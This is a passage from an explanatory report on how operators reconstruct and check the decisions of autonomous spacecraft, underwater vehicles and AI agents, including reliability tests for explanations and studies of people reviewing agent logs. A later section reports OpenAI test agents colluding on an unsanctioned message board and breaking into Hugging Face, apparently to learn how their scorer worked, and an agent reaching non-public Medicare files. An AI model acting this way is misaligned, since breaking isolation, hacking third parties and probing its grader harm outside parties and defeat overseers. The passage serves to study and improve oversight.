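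Explanations for a distant operator should therefore answer the likely follow-up questions as well as the first one. Suppose an underwater vehicle comes home early and sends "Skipped survey lines 14 to 16: low battery". The operator will want to know how low the battery was, what the limit was, why it ran down, and whether the vehicle could still finish the job. A better message, with invented values, would be:

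"The vehicle skipped lines 14 to 16. The battery was at 31%, and finishing them would have left 17%, below the 20% reserve. The current against the vehicle was 0.4 m/s, and the plan assumed 0.2 m/s. A reserve of 17% or less would have allowed all three lines."

The last sentence is especially useful because it lets the operator act without first asking what would have changed the vehicle's decision. If the sea is calm and a ship is waiting, they can lower the reserve and send the vehicle back.

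The vehicle has to predict which alternative the operator will compare its action with. The plan is a likely one, because an operator who knows the plan will ask why the vehicle didn't follow it. Participants in Winikoff's study sometimes got an answer to a question they hadn't asked, but in a live conversation they could have asked again. Asking again takes longer over a slow link, so it is worth including the planner's second choice and the constraint that ruled it out, even if the operator often ignores them.

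If a vehicle has 200 bytes to explain a decision, the inputs to that decision are a better use of them than a well-written paragraph. No message can anticipate every question, but engineers who have the inputs can answer many questions the message didn't cover by rerunning the decision on an identical copy of the planner, without using the link again.

Operators can save round trips by sending conditional requests. For example, "Send the battery readings from 10:00 to 11:00, and if the thruster current exceeded 12 amps, send that too" answers two questions in one round trip. Operators also need to allow for the time it takes to send commands. On Deep Space 1, changing one or two alarm limits meant resending the whole 15-kilobyte settings file, which could take several minutes over the low-gain antenna.

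### When nothing arrives

The July 2015 emergency began when New Horizons stopped communicating at 1:54 p.m. The team first confirmed that the ground system and the antenna were set up correctly, and asked for backup equipment in case something on Earth had failed. The signal returned at 3:11 p.m., after 77 minutes without contact.

Later analysis found that the main computer had been compressing data while writing the flyby commands to permanent memory, and couldn't keep up with both. When the monitoring software stopped detecting the main computer's regular "heartbeat" signal, it switched to the backup computer. The spacecraft had not hit anything, and its onboard response had worked as designed, but for the first hour operators on Earth could not tell whether it had been destroyed.

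Silence can mean that the vehicle is dead, that its antenna points the wrong way, or that only the part that sends reports has failed. The fault may also be on the ground. In the Deep Space 1 tests, strong wind halted the receiving antenna, and another time the spacecraft began sending tones before it had risen above the station's horizon. Sue and colleagues recommend checking the ground equipment first and then searching with larger antennas. Those checks are quick and require no action from the spacecraft.

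One missed tone is weak evidence of a lasting fault, but several in a row are much stronger evidence. Suppose a lasting fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of silencing a vehicle on any given day, and the ground misses a healthy vehicle's daily tone 1 time in 20. The probability of a lasting fault is about 2% after one missed tone, 30% after two, and 89% after three. This calculation assumes that each miss is independent, an assumption that fails if the ground station has the wrong frequency all week. Missed tones also can't distinguish a dead vehicle from one with a misaligned antenna. Sherwood and colleagues point out more generally that operators need both the time since the last tone and the history of tones to interpret what they receive.

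Planners of SIRTF, a space telescope, considered a cheaper scheme in which the telescope would send a single tone only if it needed help. This could have cut the time to notice a problem from 12 hours to 2. But Sherwood and colleagues point out that silence would then mean either that the telescope was fine or that it was too badly damaged to transmit. Sending a tone when all is well avoids this ambiguity.

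Operators can learn more when reports stop if the vehicle also sends a second, independent signal. An acoustic pinger with its own battery, for example, keeps working if the main computer fails. If operators can still hear the pinger after the reports stop, the vehicle is still there and someone may be able to recover it. Voyager 1's controllers were in a similar position in 2023, when its signal kept arriving without readable data.

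The underwater vehicle Ran had no such link to its operators when it disappeared under Antarctic ice in 2024. Silence is normal during a long dive under an ice shelf, so operators can't tell from it that something is wrong until the vehicle misses its meeting point. By then, the problem may have begun many hours earlier. A collision, a power failure and a navigation error that led Ran to the wrong exit would all have produced the same silence, and any onboard records that could show which one happened were lost with the vehicle.

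The operator of an under-ice vehicle has to do most of the reporting work before the dive. They can set a time after which they will treat silence as a problem, and keep a copy of the planned route and the rules for turning back so that searchers know where to start. The vehicle can send its state and latest decisions while it is still within range of a ship at the ice edge. Making several short dives and copying all the data after each one also risks less than making one long dive, although some places under the ice are too far from the edge to reach on a short dive.

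### Records that nobody read

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later. The agent's records were available to the company without any delay from ice or distance, but no one had read them.

Reading speed also limits how much a software agent can report to its operator. At 250 words a minute, an operator can read about 2,500 words in ten minutes. This is roughly 15 kB of text, a fifth of what the slow link described at the start of this section carries in the same time. An agent that works overnight can easily write megabytes of logs, so the operator would not have time to read them all even if the agent sent them.

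The first message should say how urgent the report is. A program outside the agent should set the urgency, since an agent that doesn't realise it has crossed a boundary won't report that it did. For example, the program could compare every address the agent contacts with a list of permitted systems and raise an urgent alert for any address not on it. The alert should include the tool call and its result, so the operator doesn't have to search the log to find out what happened.

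Operators can overlook an alert as easily as a log. For Deep Space 1, Sherwood and colleagues planned to send routine tones by email, significant ones by pager, and emergencies perhaps by automated phone call. Someone would have to acknowledge each notification within a set time. DeCoste and colleagues describe a fully automatic version that would go through a list of team members until one responded. False alarms would soon wear out the people on that list, so these systems need the same patient adjustment as Deep Space 1's temperature limits.

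The monitoring program can also fail, in which case the operator receives no alerts, just as on a quiet night. The program should therefore send its own version of the green tone, such as "Checked 4,112 tool calls up to 06:00, none outside the permitted systems". If that message is missing or shows fewer calls than the agent's log, the operator knows that part of the night went unchecked.

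## Reconstructing what happened after contact resumes

When a spacecraft comes back into contact, its operators may have telemetry channels with gaps, a list of event records and perhaps a few decision traces. From these they have to work out what the spacecraft did, what condition it is in, and why it made its decisions. Researchers at JPL designed a workflow for this and tried it on their hypothetical mission to Neptune and Triton. Much of the work happens before the spacecraft goes out of contact, because the operators will need something to compare the telemetry with.

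### Recording the intent and simulating the outcomes

In the workflow that Castano and colleagues describe, scientists first enter their goals, such as watching for plumes (jets that erupt from Triton's surface), along with priorities and a measure of progress. If the mission needs ten plume observations, for example, each one counts for 10%. The scientists can list more goals than will fit, because they rank them all and expect the spacecraft to leave out those near the bottom.

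The people who analyse the telemetry also need this list, because they can't judge whether the spacecraft was right to skip a target without knowing how important the target was. Castano and colleagues note that planning and analysis teams have historically built their own tools with little coordination.

Next, the team lists what could vary, such as the length of each activity, the number of active plumes and the chance of a camera fault. A program picks each value from a probability distribution, simulates the spacecraft with its planning software, and stores the result as a predict, a simulated forecast of telemetry made before the run. Conventional missions usually have one predict for a given situation, but this workflow produces thousands, so the software groups them by which goals the spacecraft achieved and what went wrong.

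### A camera reset over Triton

In the scenario that JPL tested with operators, earlier telemetry had revealed a new plume. The team asked the spacecraft to photograph the plume if the onboard detector found it still active, and also wanted pictures of two features already in the plan. The spacecraft found and photographed the plume. But the camera reset during the pass, and the spacecraft photographed only the less important of the two features.

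Here, A is the more important feature and B is the other. An operator who saw only the pictures might think the planner had ranked B above A. The table shows how 10,000 predictions for this pass might be grouped. The total and the 200 runs with all three pictures match the simulation results shown to the operators, but the other figures are invented.

| Outcome | Number of predicts |
|---|---|
| New plume and A | 6,100 |
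| A and B, no plume detected | 2,700 |
| New plume, A and B | 200 |
| New plume and B, after a camera reset | 400 |
| Any other outcome after a camera reset | 100 |
| Everything else | 500 |

The operators could then work through the following steps.

1. They remove the predicts that don't match the known events. Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, point out that if the spacecraft detected an event, simulations without that event are uninformative. Here the telemetry includes a camera reset, which leaves 500 predicts.
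2. They find the group nearest to the telemetry. Of the 500 predicts with a reset, 400 ended with pictures of the new plume and B. Before the pass, this outcome had a probability of only 4%, but given a reset it had a probability of 80%. The missing picture of A is therefore no reason to suspect a second fault.
3. They list the event records that appear only in the telemetry or only in the predicts. Suppose all 400 predicts include "camera self-test passed" after the reset, but the telemetry doesn't. The camera may have skipped the test, or the link may have lost the record. If the spacecraft numbers its event records, a gap in the numbers would point to the link.
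4. They estimate the values that the spacecraft didn't measure or send, such as the battery charge while the camera was restarting.
5. They explain the decision. Suppose the decision trace shows that A went out of view at 14:09, the camera was ready again at 14:11, and B stayed in view until 14:20. By then B was the only one of the two that the spacecraft could still photograph. The engineers can check this by rerunning the planner without the reset. If it then chooses A, the reset cost them that picture.

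This explains why the planner chose B, but not why the camera reset. The planner's records probably don't show the cause of the reset, so the camera's engineers would need to investigate it separately.

The fifth step needs the trace because operators can only guess the reason from a matching group. In the 400 predicts, the planner skipped A because it had run out of time. The real spacecraft might have skipped A because of a pointing problem that nobody had simulated and still returned the same pictures. One engineer in JPL's study suggested looking through the groups when data was missing, to get "a sense of what the onboard planner chose" before the real answer arrived. This is a good way to decide which data to request first, as long as nobody treats the guess as confirmed.

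A close match also doesn't mean the spacecraft is healthy. The predicts include simulated faults, so a spacecraft with a faulty camera can closely match one of them.

### Five passes without a plume

Castano and colleagues ask how an operator should interpret a report that the spacecraft found no plume. There may have been no plume, the detector may have missed one, or the detector may have failed. Sending every picture to Earth would settle the question, but the link is too slow. Operators can instead combine the results of several passes with what they know about the detector.

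The figures in this example are invented. Suppose plumes are present on 30% of passes. A working detector catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the passes without a plume. Before the first pass, the operators think there is a 5% chance that the detector is dead, meaning it never reports anything.

A working detector can report nothing either because it missed a plume or because there was no plume and no false alarm:

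0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.06 + 0.665 = 0.725

If the passes are independent, the probability that a working detector reports nothing five times in a row is 0.725⁵, or about 0.200. For a dead detector the probability is 1. Bayes' rule weights each of these by how likely that state of the detector was beforehand:

P(dead | five passes with no detection) = 0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.200) ≈ 0.21

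The five empty reports have raised the probability that the detector is dead from 5% to about 21%, so it is probably still working. A dead detector would become more likely than a working one after ten passes without a detection. A single detection would rule out a dead detector, which by definition never reports one.

By the same figures, if the spacecraft reports no detection on five passes, there is still about a 45% chance that it missed a plume on at least one of them. An operator therefore can't take the five reports to mean that there were no plumes.

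The result depends heavily on the model, as the next table shows. The telemetry is the same in every row.

| Assumption | Probability that the detector is dead |
|---|---|
| As above, with plumes on 30% of passes | 21% |
| Plumes on 10% of passes | 9% |
| Plumes on 60% of passes | 63% |
| One plume site, active on all five passes (30% chance) or on none | 9% |

If the scientists believe plumes are present on 60% of passes but the true figure is 10%, the operators might spend weeks looking for a fault that probably isn't there. The last row shows what happens if the passes aren't independent. If all five cover a site that is quiet for months, the later ones add much less evidence than the calculation assumes.

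A model can also leave out the true cause. Castano and colleagues mention that the detector's threshold may be too high. Suppose this also has a 5% chance, and that a detector with this fault catches only 10% of plumes and never raises a false alarm. After five passes without a detection, there is an 18% probability that the detector is dead and a 16% probability that its threshold is too high. The first calculation could not have found the second fault because it included only a working detector or a dead one.

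The operators could distinguish between these faults by having the spacecraft run the detector on a stored picture of a faint plume that it had detected before. A dead detector would report nothing, and so would one with its threshold set too high, but the second would detect the plume once the threshold was lowered. This test takes one command and a few bytes of reply.

### Models for a whole spacecraft

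Operators of a real spacecraft are uncertain about much more than one detector. Vaquero and colleagues use a hidden Markov model for states such as whether a plume is present. The model includes the probability that the state will change between passes, so it can account for plumes that last for months.

For continuous quantities, the reconstruction can use a factor graph, a network that connects each quantity to the measurements and other quantities it depends on. A program looks for the set of values that fits them all best. It can also test whether the fit improves when it leaves out one measurement as faulty. In an example from Castano and colleagues, the magnetic field seems to jump briefly, but such a jump is unlikely under the model, so the program considers whether the magnetometer gave a bad reading.

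The same imagined mission also looks for magnetic reconnection, in which field lines suddenly join up. These events have high scientific value and are hard to predict, so the onboard software has to monitor for them. A model that treats every abrupt change as a sensor fault could discard the events the instrument was meant to detect. The operators should therefore keep the rejected readings and show which ones the model left out.

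Models of the same spacecraft can also disagree. If an engineer lowers the detector's catch rate in one model and forgets to change the other, two tools will give the operator different probabilities from the same telemetry. Vaquero and colleagues found it hard to keep such models consistent automatically, so they had one engineer approve every change and make sure the owners of the other models updated theirs.

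### The first study had six participants

Castano and colleagues tried out the workflow with six people. Two were from the project team and already knew the scenario. The other four worked on JPL flight projects, as an instrument scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. Over three days, they set goals, reviewed simulations and analysed the telemetry from the pass with the camera reset.

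The tools were click-through mock-ups that a facilitator operated at the participants' request. The researchers transcribed the discussions and grouped similar comments, so the results are qualitative. The study had no comparison group using ordinary tools.

The participants generally completed their tasks. When analysing the telemetry, they compared it with the different groups of predicts, much as they would compare it with a single predict on an ordinary mission. They mostly used the timeline and paid less attention to the diagram of task dependencies. The researchers think that more complicated plans might need both, and that the groups will need more work once a plan has 20 or more groups.

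Some of the most useful comments were about planning. The participants first saw only rough predictions, then learned from the detailed simulations that there was a 2% chance of getting all three pictures. One scientist said that a team could have spent a month arguing over which observation to give up and then found that all three were possible. Another saw the probability of their observation fall from almost 100% to 70% when the team added the new plume, and felt the change had compromised it.

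In a second, somewhat larger study, described in JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2022), eight JPL scientists and operators worked through two simulated flybys of Triton. They had several faults to investigate, and competing goals led to scheduling decisions that weren't obvious. JPL reports that the tools supported the necessary analysis and helped users trust the software.

Neither study reports how often participants' accounts of events were correct. The researchers knew what had happened in the simulation, so a future study could measure this by asking each participant what the spacecraft did, why it did it and how sure they were, and then comparing the answers with the simulation's record.

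### Tools for replaying the plan

In 2023, JPL had an interactive prototype called Plan Reconstruction. It shows what a spacecraft planned at each stage, what it then did, and how resources such as power changed. It gets the start, end and status of each task from event records that the flight software already produces, so a mission wouldn't have to change that software.

Where measurements are sparse, the tool estimates a resource with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's forecast with a measurement and gives more weight to the more certain of the two. Suppose the forecast battery charge is 60%, with a standard error of 4 points, and the measured charge is 54%, with a standard error of 2 points. The weight on the measurement is 4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.8, so the estimate is 60 − 0.8 × 6 = 55.2%.

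The filter uses the same resource models as the onboard planner, which saves work but means that any error in the models affects both. If the models underestimate how much power a heater uses, the filter will overestimate the battery's charge whenever it has no recent reading. Operators should therefore check the gap between forecast and reading as well as the estimate. If the battery is 6 points lower than forecast after every use of the heater, the model is probably wrong or the heater is failing.

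A second tool, the Downlink Inspector, shows why the planner scheduled a task at a particular time. It lists the task's priority, the order in which the planner scheduled the tasks, and the times each constraint allowed. For the Triton pass, it could show that no time remained for feature A once the camera was ready.

JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023) reports that "why" meant different things to people in different roles. When a picture is missing, a scientist may want to know which observation took its place, while a power engineer may want to know what drained the battery. JPL also found that missions are less likely to adopt a tool if they have to build new models for it. JPL recommends adding an autonomy engineer to both the planning and analysis teams, since the analysts need to understand the software and the intent behind the goals.

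### Scoring the match

In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft: Downlink Analysis of Onboard Decisions and Execution Anomalies*, Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano (2024) tried to measure how closely a run matches its predictions. This is difficult when activities start late. Suppose an instrument's predicted power is 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 1 watts and the telemetry reads 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1. The instrument did what the operators expected, one step late, but a step-by-step comparison would show two errors of 4 watts each.

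The researchers used dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that allows for people who speak at different speeds. It can match one moment in the telemetry with several in the predict, or the other way round. For moment p in the telemetry and moment q in the predict, it calculates

cost(p, q) = mismatch(p, q) + the smallest of cost(p − 1, q), cost(p, q − 1) and cost(p − 1, q − 1)

In the power example, this matches the two initial 1s in the prediction with the three in the telemetry, then the 5s with the 5s, so the total difference is 0. The method therefore ignores the delay, even if the delay was the first sign of a motor slowing down. Operators need to check the start times separately.

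The researchers calculated one score for the tasks, based on how far their times overlapped, and another for the spacecraft's resources. Each score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as a perfect match. They tested the method on a one-hour simulation with ten tasks, making 150 predicts by adding errors and noise to a single run. They then scored two further simulated runs:

| Run | Average task score | Average resource score |
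|---|---|---|
| Similar to the predicts | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Different from the predicts | 0.0014 | 0.13 |

This shows that the scores can distinguish two very different runs. With only two test runs, neither of them borderline, the rates of false alarms and missed faults remain unknown. All 150 predicts were also variations on one run, whereas a real planner could produce several very different kinds of valid run.

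The method averages the two scores to find the closest prediction, but an operator should also read them separately. A spacecraft with a weakening battery might carry out every task on time and score 0.95 for tasks and 0.55 for resources. Its average would be 0.75, the same as for a run with small differences from the prediction in both.

A task can also score high when its results are bad. Bhamidipati and colleagues give the example of a vibrating spacecraft that takes three blurry pictures. The pictures are useless, but the software records the task as a success because the camera carried out its commands. The 2024 method doesn't yet lower the score in such cases.

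### Perseverance and CADRE

JPL says the project behind these tools builds on software for the Perseverance rover mission, including Crosscheck, which explains why an activity is missing from a schedule. The 2024 paper mentions Perseverance's onboard planner as a possible future use for the new methods. The rover's engineers can already reconstruct a decision by rerunning the onboard scheduling code.

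JPL also planned to use the new tools for CADRE, a project to send three small cooperating rovers to the Moon. In 2022, it wanted to include the tools in CADRE's readiness tests, and its 2023 plans had CADRE on the Moon in 2024. The rovers didn't launch that year, and the tests in the 2024 paper used only simulated data. The evidence for the tools therefore still comes from mock-ups and simulations, not from a real spacecraft that surprised its operators.

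### Why Deep Space 1's Remote Agent stalled

In May 1999, NASA gave an artificial intelligence program called Remote Agent control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. The program received goals from the ground, made a plan to achieve them, carried it out and responded to faults. On 18 May, the second day of the experiment, the plan called for the ion engine to stop thrusting, but the engine kept running, and engineers had to explain why.

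Operators first compared what had happened with the plan. The engine should have shut down but hadn't, and nothing that should have followed the shutdown had happened either. Telemetry showed that the rest of Remote Agent was still running. This was good evidence that the program had stopped partway through its plan and hadn't crashed, but it didn't show why it had stopped.

The engineers traced the stall to a timing fault in the part of the program that carried out plans. Two processes had to wait for signals from each other. One would check whether a signal had arrived and, if it hadn't, sleep until it came. The code should have prevented interruptions between the check and the sleep, but it lacked that protection. If the signal arrived in that gap, the process missed it and went to sleep anyway, leaving the two processes waiting for each other indefinitely.

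This explanation needed a different kind of evidence than the telemetry that revealed the stall. The engineers had the program's code and could show that this order of steps was possible and would produce exactly what they had seen. Rerunning the program with the same inputs would have been a poor test, because the fault depended on a tiny difference in timing and had never appeared in ground testing, and a normal rerun doesn't refute a timing fault. An engineer has to force the two steps into the bad order or record their order in flight.

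The engine was still running because Remote Agent had stalled, without any decision to continue. A program that explains actions by their goals would have got this wrong. It might have attributed the continued thrusting to the spacecraft's need for more speed, which was one of the original reasons for thrusting. Before asking why a system chose an action, an operator should check whether it made a choice at all, for instance by looking for a new plan or decision trace from that time.

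The team judged that the fault was unlikely to happen again so soon and ran a shorter experiment on 21 May without correcting the code. Remote Agent completed its tests. JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports* record that by the end of June, every technology on board except autonomous navigation had received all its required testing.

### What OpenAI's agents did, and their probable motive

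In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

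These findings need different kinds of evidence. An investigator can count messages and files without interpreting them. The number of agents that took part depends on what counts as taking part. An agent that ran a command against Hugging Face clearly did, but one that only gave advice on the board is a harder case. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, so investigators don't have to rely on the agents' accounts to know it happened.

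The motive is an inference, and METR worded it cautiously. Evidence for it could come from what the agents wrote and did. Their written reasoning may leave out what influenced them, as the tests with planted hints showed. Messages that other agents acted on may be somewhat better evidence, because the group used them to coordinate the attack. But a message can influence other agents without giving the sender's real reason.

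The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If one agent wrote on the board that the group needed to understand the scorer, hundreds of others could have read and repeated it, so seven hundred matching statements might come from a single source. An investigator should give more weight to reasons an agent wrote down before it first read the board.

An agent's actions are useful evidence of its motive when the two possible motives would lead to different actions. An agent that wanted the answers would look for them and submit them, while one that wanted to understand the scorer would look for the scoring rules and might ignore a file of answers. Many other steps, such as gaining access, fit both motives equally well, so they aren't evidence for either.

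OpenAI could contain the agents without knowing their motive, but the motive matters for preventing another attack. If the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked, a clear description of the scoring might remove much of their reason to break in. Engineers could test this in a sealed copy of the evaluation by giving the description to half the groups and comparing how often each half tries to get out. If the groups with the description try just as often, the inferred motive is probably wrong or incomplete.

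## Testing an account before relying on it

Engineers need to test separately whether an account is true of the system and whether it helps an operator decide. They can test whether it is true without any operators, by changing something in a simulation and checking whether the account changes with it. To test whether it helps, they need people to make decisions whose right answers the engineers already know.

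Readers' approval can't replace the first test, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati found in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether a language model had correctly answered hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. Participants who read the reasoning text that the model had written before its answer called it helpful for understanding how the model reached that answer 56.5% of the time. Others read an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. They called it helpful 83% of the time, although the argument had played no part in producing the answer.

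A true account can also be useless, as when a robot's only reason for any action is that it maximises its reward.

### Planting a cause and asking for the reason

The tests with planted hints in language models are one case of a procedure that works for any system an engineer can simulate. Suppose the survey vehicle's controller surfaces for a GPS fix, a leak or a low battery. One trial goes like this:

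1. A program picks a starting state and a cause at random, such as a leak signal on survey line 6 when no GPS fix is due.
2. The engineer runs the simulation with the leak signal and records the vehicle's action and the account of it.
3. Somebody who doesn't know which cause the program picked writes down the cause that the account names.
4. The engineer restores the starting state, removes the leak signal and runs the simulation again. If the vehicle now stays down, the leak caused the ascent, and the account is false if it named something else.

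Some trials should include a decoy, a condition that looks like a reason for the decision but doesn't affect it. The last row of this table is an example.

| Planted condition | Action | Action after removing it | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak signal, no fix due | Surfaces | Stays down | "Leak detected" | "GPS fix due" |
| Position error rises above its limit | Surfaces | Stays down | "GPS fix due" | "Low battery" |
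| Battery falls to 35%, well above the 20% reserve, while a fix is due | Surfaces | Still surfaces | "GPS fix due" | "Low battery" |

The procedure can go wrong in several ways. The tool that plants the leak may write "simulated leak" to the same log that the explanation software reads, which reveals the answer. If a second rule would have raised the vehicle anyway, the engineer has to keep that rule from firing in the rerun, or a true account will look false. With an agent built on a language model, one pair of runs can differ by chance, so the engineer needs perhaps 30 runs with the cause and 30 without.

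The scorer should count a vague answer such as "surfacing for operational reasons" as no answer, because it fits every cause. A system that always replied "unknown" would never give a false explanation, so the engineer should also require a specific cause in, say, 90% of the trials. In a few extra trials, the engineer should make "unknown" the right answer, for example by deleting the decision trace. If the software still states a definite reason, it isn't getting its reasons from the trace.

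### Why 59 trials

Suppose an account is false 5% of the time. The probability of getting through *n* independent trials without a false one is 0.95ⁿ:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If at least 5% of a system's explanations are false, it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without a false one. So 59 trials without a false explanation support, at 95% confidence, a false rate below 5%. The other figures in this table come from the same calculation.

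| False rate to rule out | Trials needed with no false explanation | Trials needed if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The engineer has to choose the column before starting the trials. Someone who gets one error in 59 trials and then runs 34 more, hoping to finish with one error in 93, has given the system two chances to pass. A system with a 5% false rate would pass this way about 7.5% of the time. After fixing a fault in the explanation software, the engineer should start again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

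A 5% rate of false explanations may still be too high, since it would mean about ten over a mission with 200 explained decisions. But a good system, whose explanations are false in only 1% of cases, would fail the test about 45% of the time.

The trials also have to differ. Running one scenario 59 times on a controller that always responds the same way gives the evidence of one trial. If the engineer divides 59 trials among six causes, each cause gets about ten, and ten clean trials for leaks only support a false rate below 26% for that cause.

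### Conditions that only long runs reach

These figures hold for conditions like those in the trials, but a long unattended run also includes others, some of which the trials missed only because they are rare. Suppose the explanation software fails whenever two sensors restart at once, which happens at one decision in 1,000. If the trials sample conditions at their natural rate, 59 trials have a 6% chance of including that case, while a run of 5,000 decisions has a 99% chance.

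Other conditions build up over time, and a set of two-minute trials would miss them. A vehicle's position estimate drifts and its storage fills. An agent's conversation grows until the program running it drops the early instructions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a developer says that after 30 minutes or an hour an agent has too much context and "starts doing random things".

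Each decision also changes the situation for the next one. A vehicle that skips three survey lines on Monday may reach Thursday with a combination of battery charge, position and leftover goals that nobody thought to test. An operator watching the vehicle might correct its course early, but without one the differences accumulate.

Engineers can test some conditions that arise late in a run by simulating several full-length runs and starting trials from states saved near the end. They can also record the range of conditions the trials covered and have the software mark any explanation given outside that range as untested. Neither measure covers conditions that the simulator leaves out, as MIRIAM's did with broken connections, so engineers should also rerun a random sample of decisions from the recorded traces after each real mission.

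### Giving operators decisions with known answers

For the second test, operators do three tasks, some with the account and some without it.

| Task | What the operator does | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Says what the vehicle will do next, for example if the current doubles | Running the simulation on |
| Find the fault | Says whether anything is wrong in a recorded run, and what | The fault that the engineer planted, or its absence |
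| Intervene | Lets the vehicle continue, stops it or changes its plan | Simulating each choice and comparing the results |

Both conditions should show the same facts about the vehicle and its surroundings, so that only the account of the decision differs. The experiments with transparency displays lacked this control.

The third task is included because people who find a fault may still respond to it badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The oversight method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct those actions.

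About half the runs should contain a fault, and engineers should report the results for sound and faulty runs separately. If an account leads operators to accept every run, they will judge all the sound runs correctly and miss every fault, which an overall score of 50% would hide. Engineers should also record how long each decision takes and how confident the operator is. An operator with 55 seconds to judge an ascent can't use an account that takes two minutes to read. Confidence matters most for the wrong decisions, because an operator who is sure that nothing is wrong has no reason to look again.

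This test needs more data than people tend to expect. An engineer needs about 90 independent judgments of faulty runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of faults that operators find. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 per condition. Several judgments by the same person provide less information than the same number from different people.

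### What happens when people check an agent's log

In several studies published in 2026, most of them small, researchers watched people check the work of AI agents or asked people how they check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

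One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct figure.

In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished tasks using one of three summaries. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may account for part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

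Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the list of requirements, linking each one to the evidence in the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
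| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With 48 judgments in each condition, the number of correct answers rose from 35 to 37. The rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer is the only effect whose 95% interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Green ticks may have contributed to this rise. The researchers put one beside each requirement that the agent's own log listed as complete, even when the log was wrong.

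In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra checks were general, such as rerunning the example they had been given. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds, which participants could expose by entering a charge and an equal refund. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence of this kind that revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

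Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, a test that plants several obvious faults within an hour probably makes operators look more careful than they would be after a quiet week.

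In ordinary work, people seem to check less than this. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched agents work. Afterwards they spot-checked by eye, looking over the summary or the list of functions. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan, which is risky because agents don't always do so. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which makes a quick look more defensible. The researchers didn't measure how many errors the developers missed.

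The log's length is part of the problem. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers as each used an agent to write one script. The engineers paid close attention while planning, but two looked away from the screen while the agent worked, and a third made the comment in the title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain the first one. Four people doing one task are too few to establish a general rate, and an operator can judge a script without knowing how many functions it has. But interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also say they skip an agent's displayed reasoning or give up on it because there is too much to read.

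### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Overreliance means accepting a system's output even though it is wrong. In experiments, explanations have sometimes reduced overreliance, perhaps by exposing the error, and sometimes increased it, perhaps by making the error sound sensible.

Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight problems, four of which the model had answered correctly. The participants knew some science but could rarely solve the problems themselves.

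| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and its full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. These figures support that claim for the one-sided argument but not for the reasoning text, which did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments on both sides. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the seven-point difference is about seven judgments, and a larger study could easily change the order.

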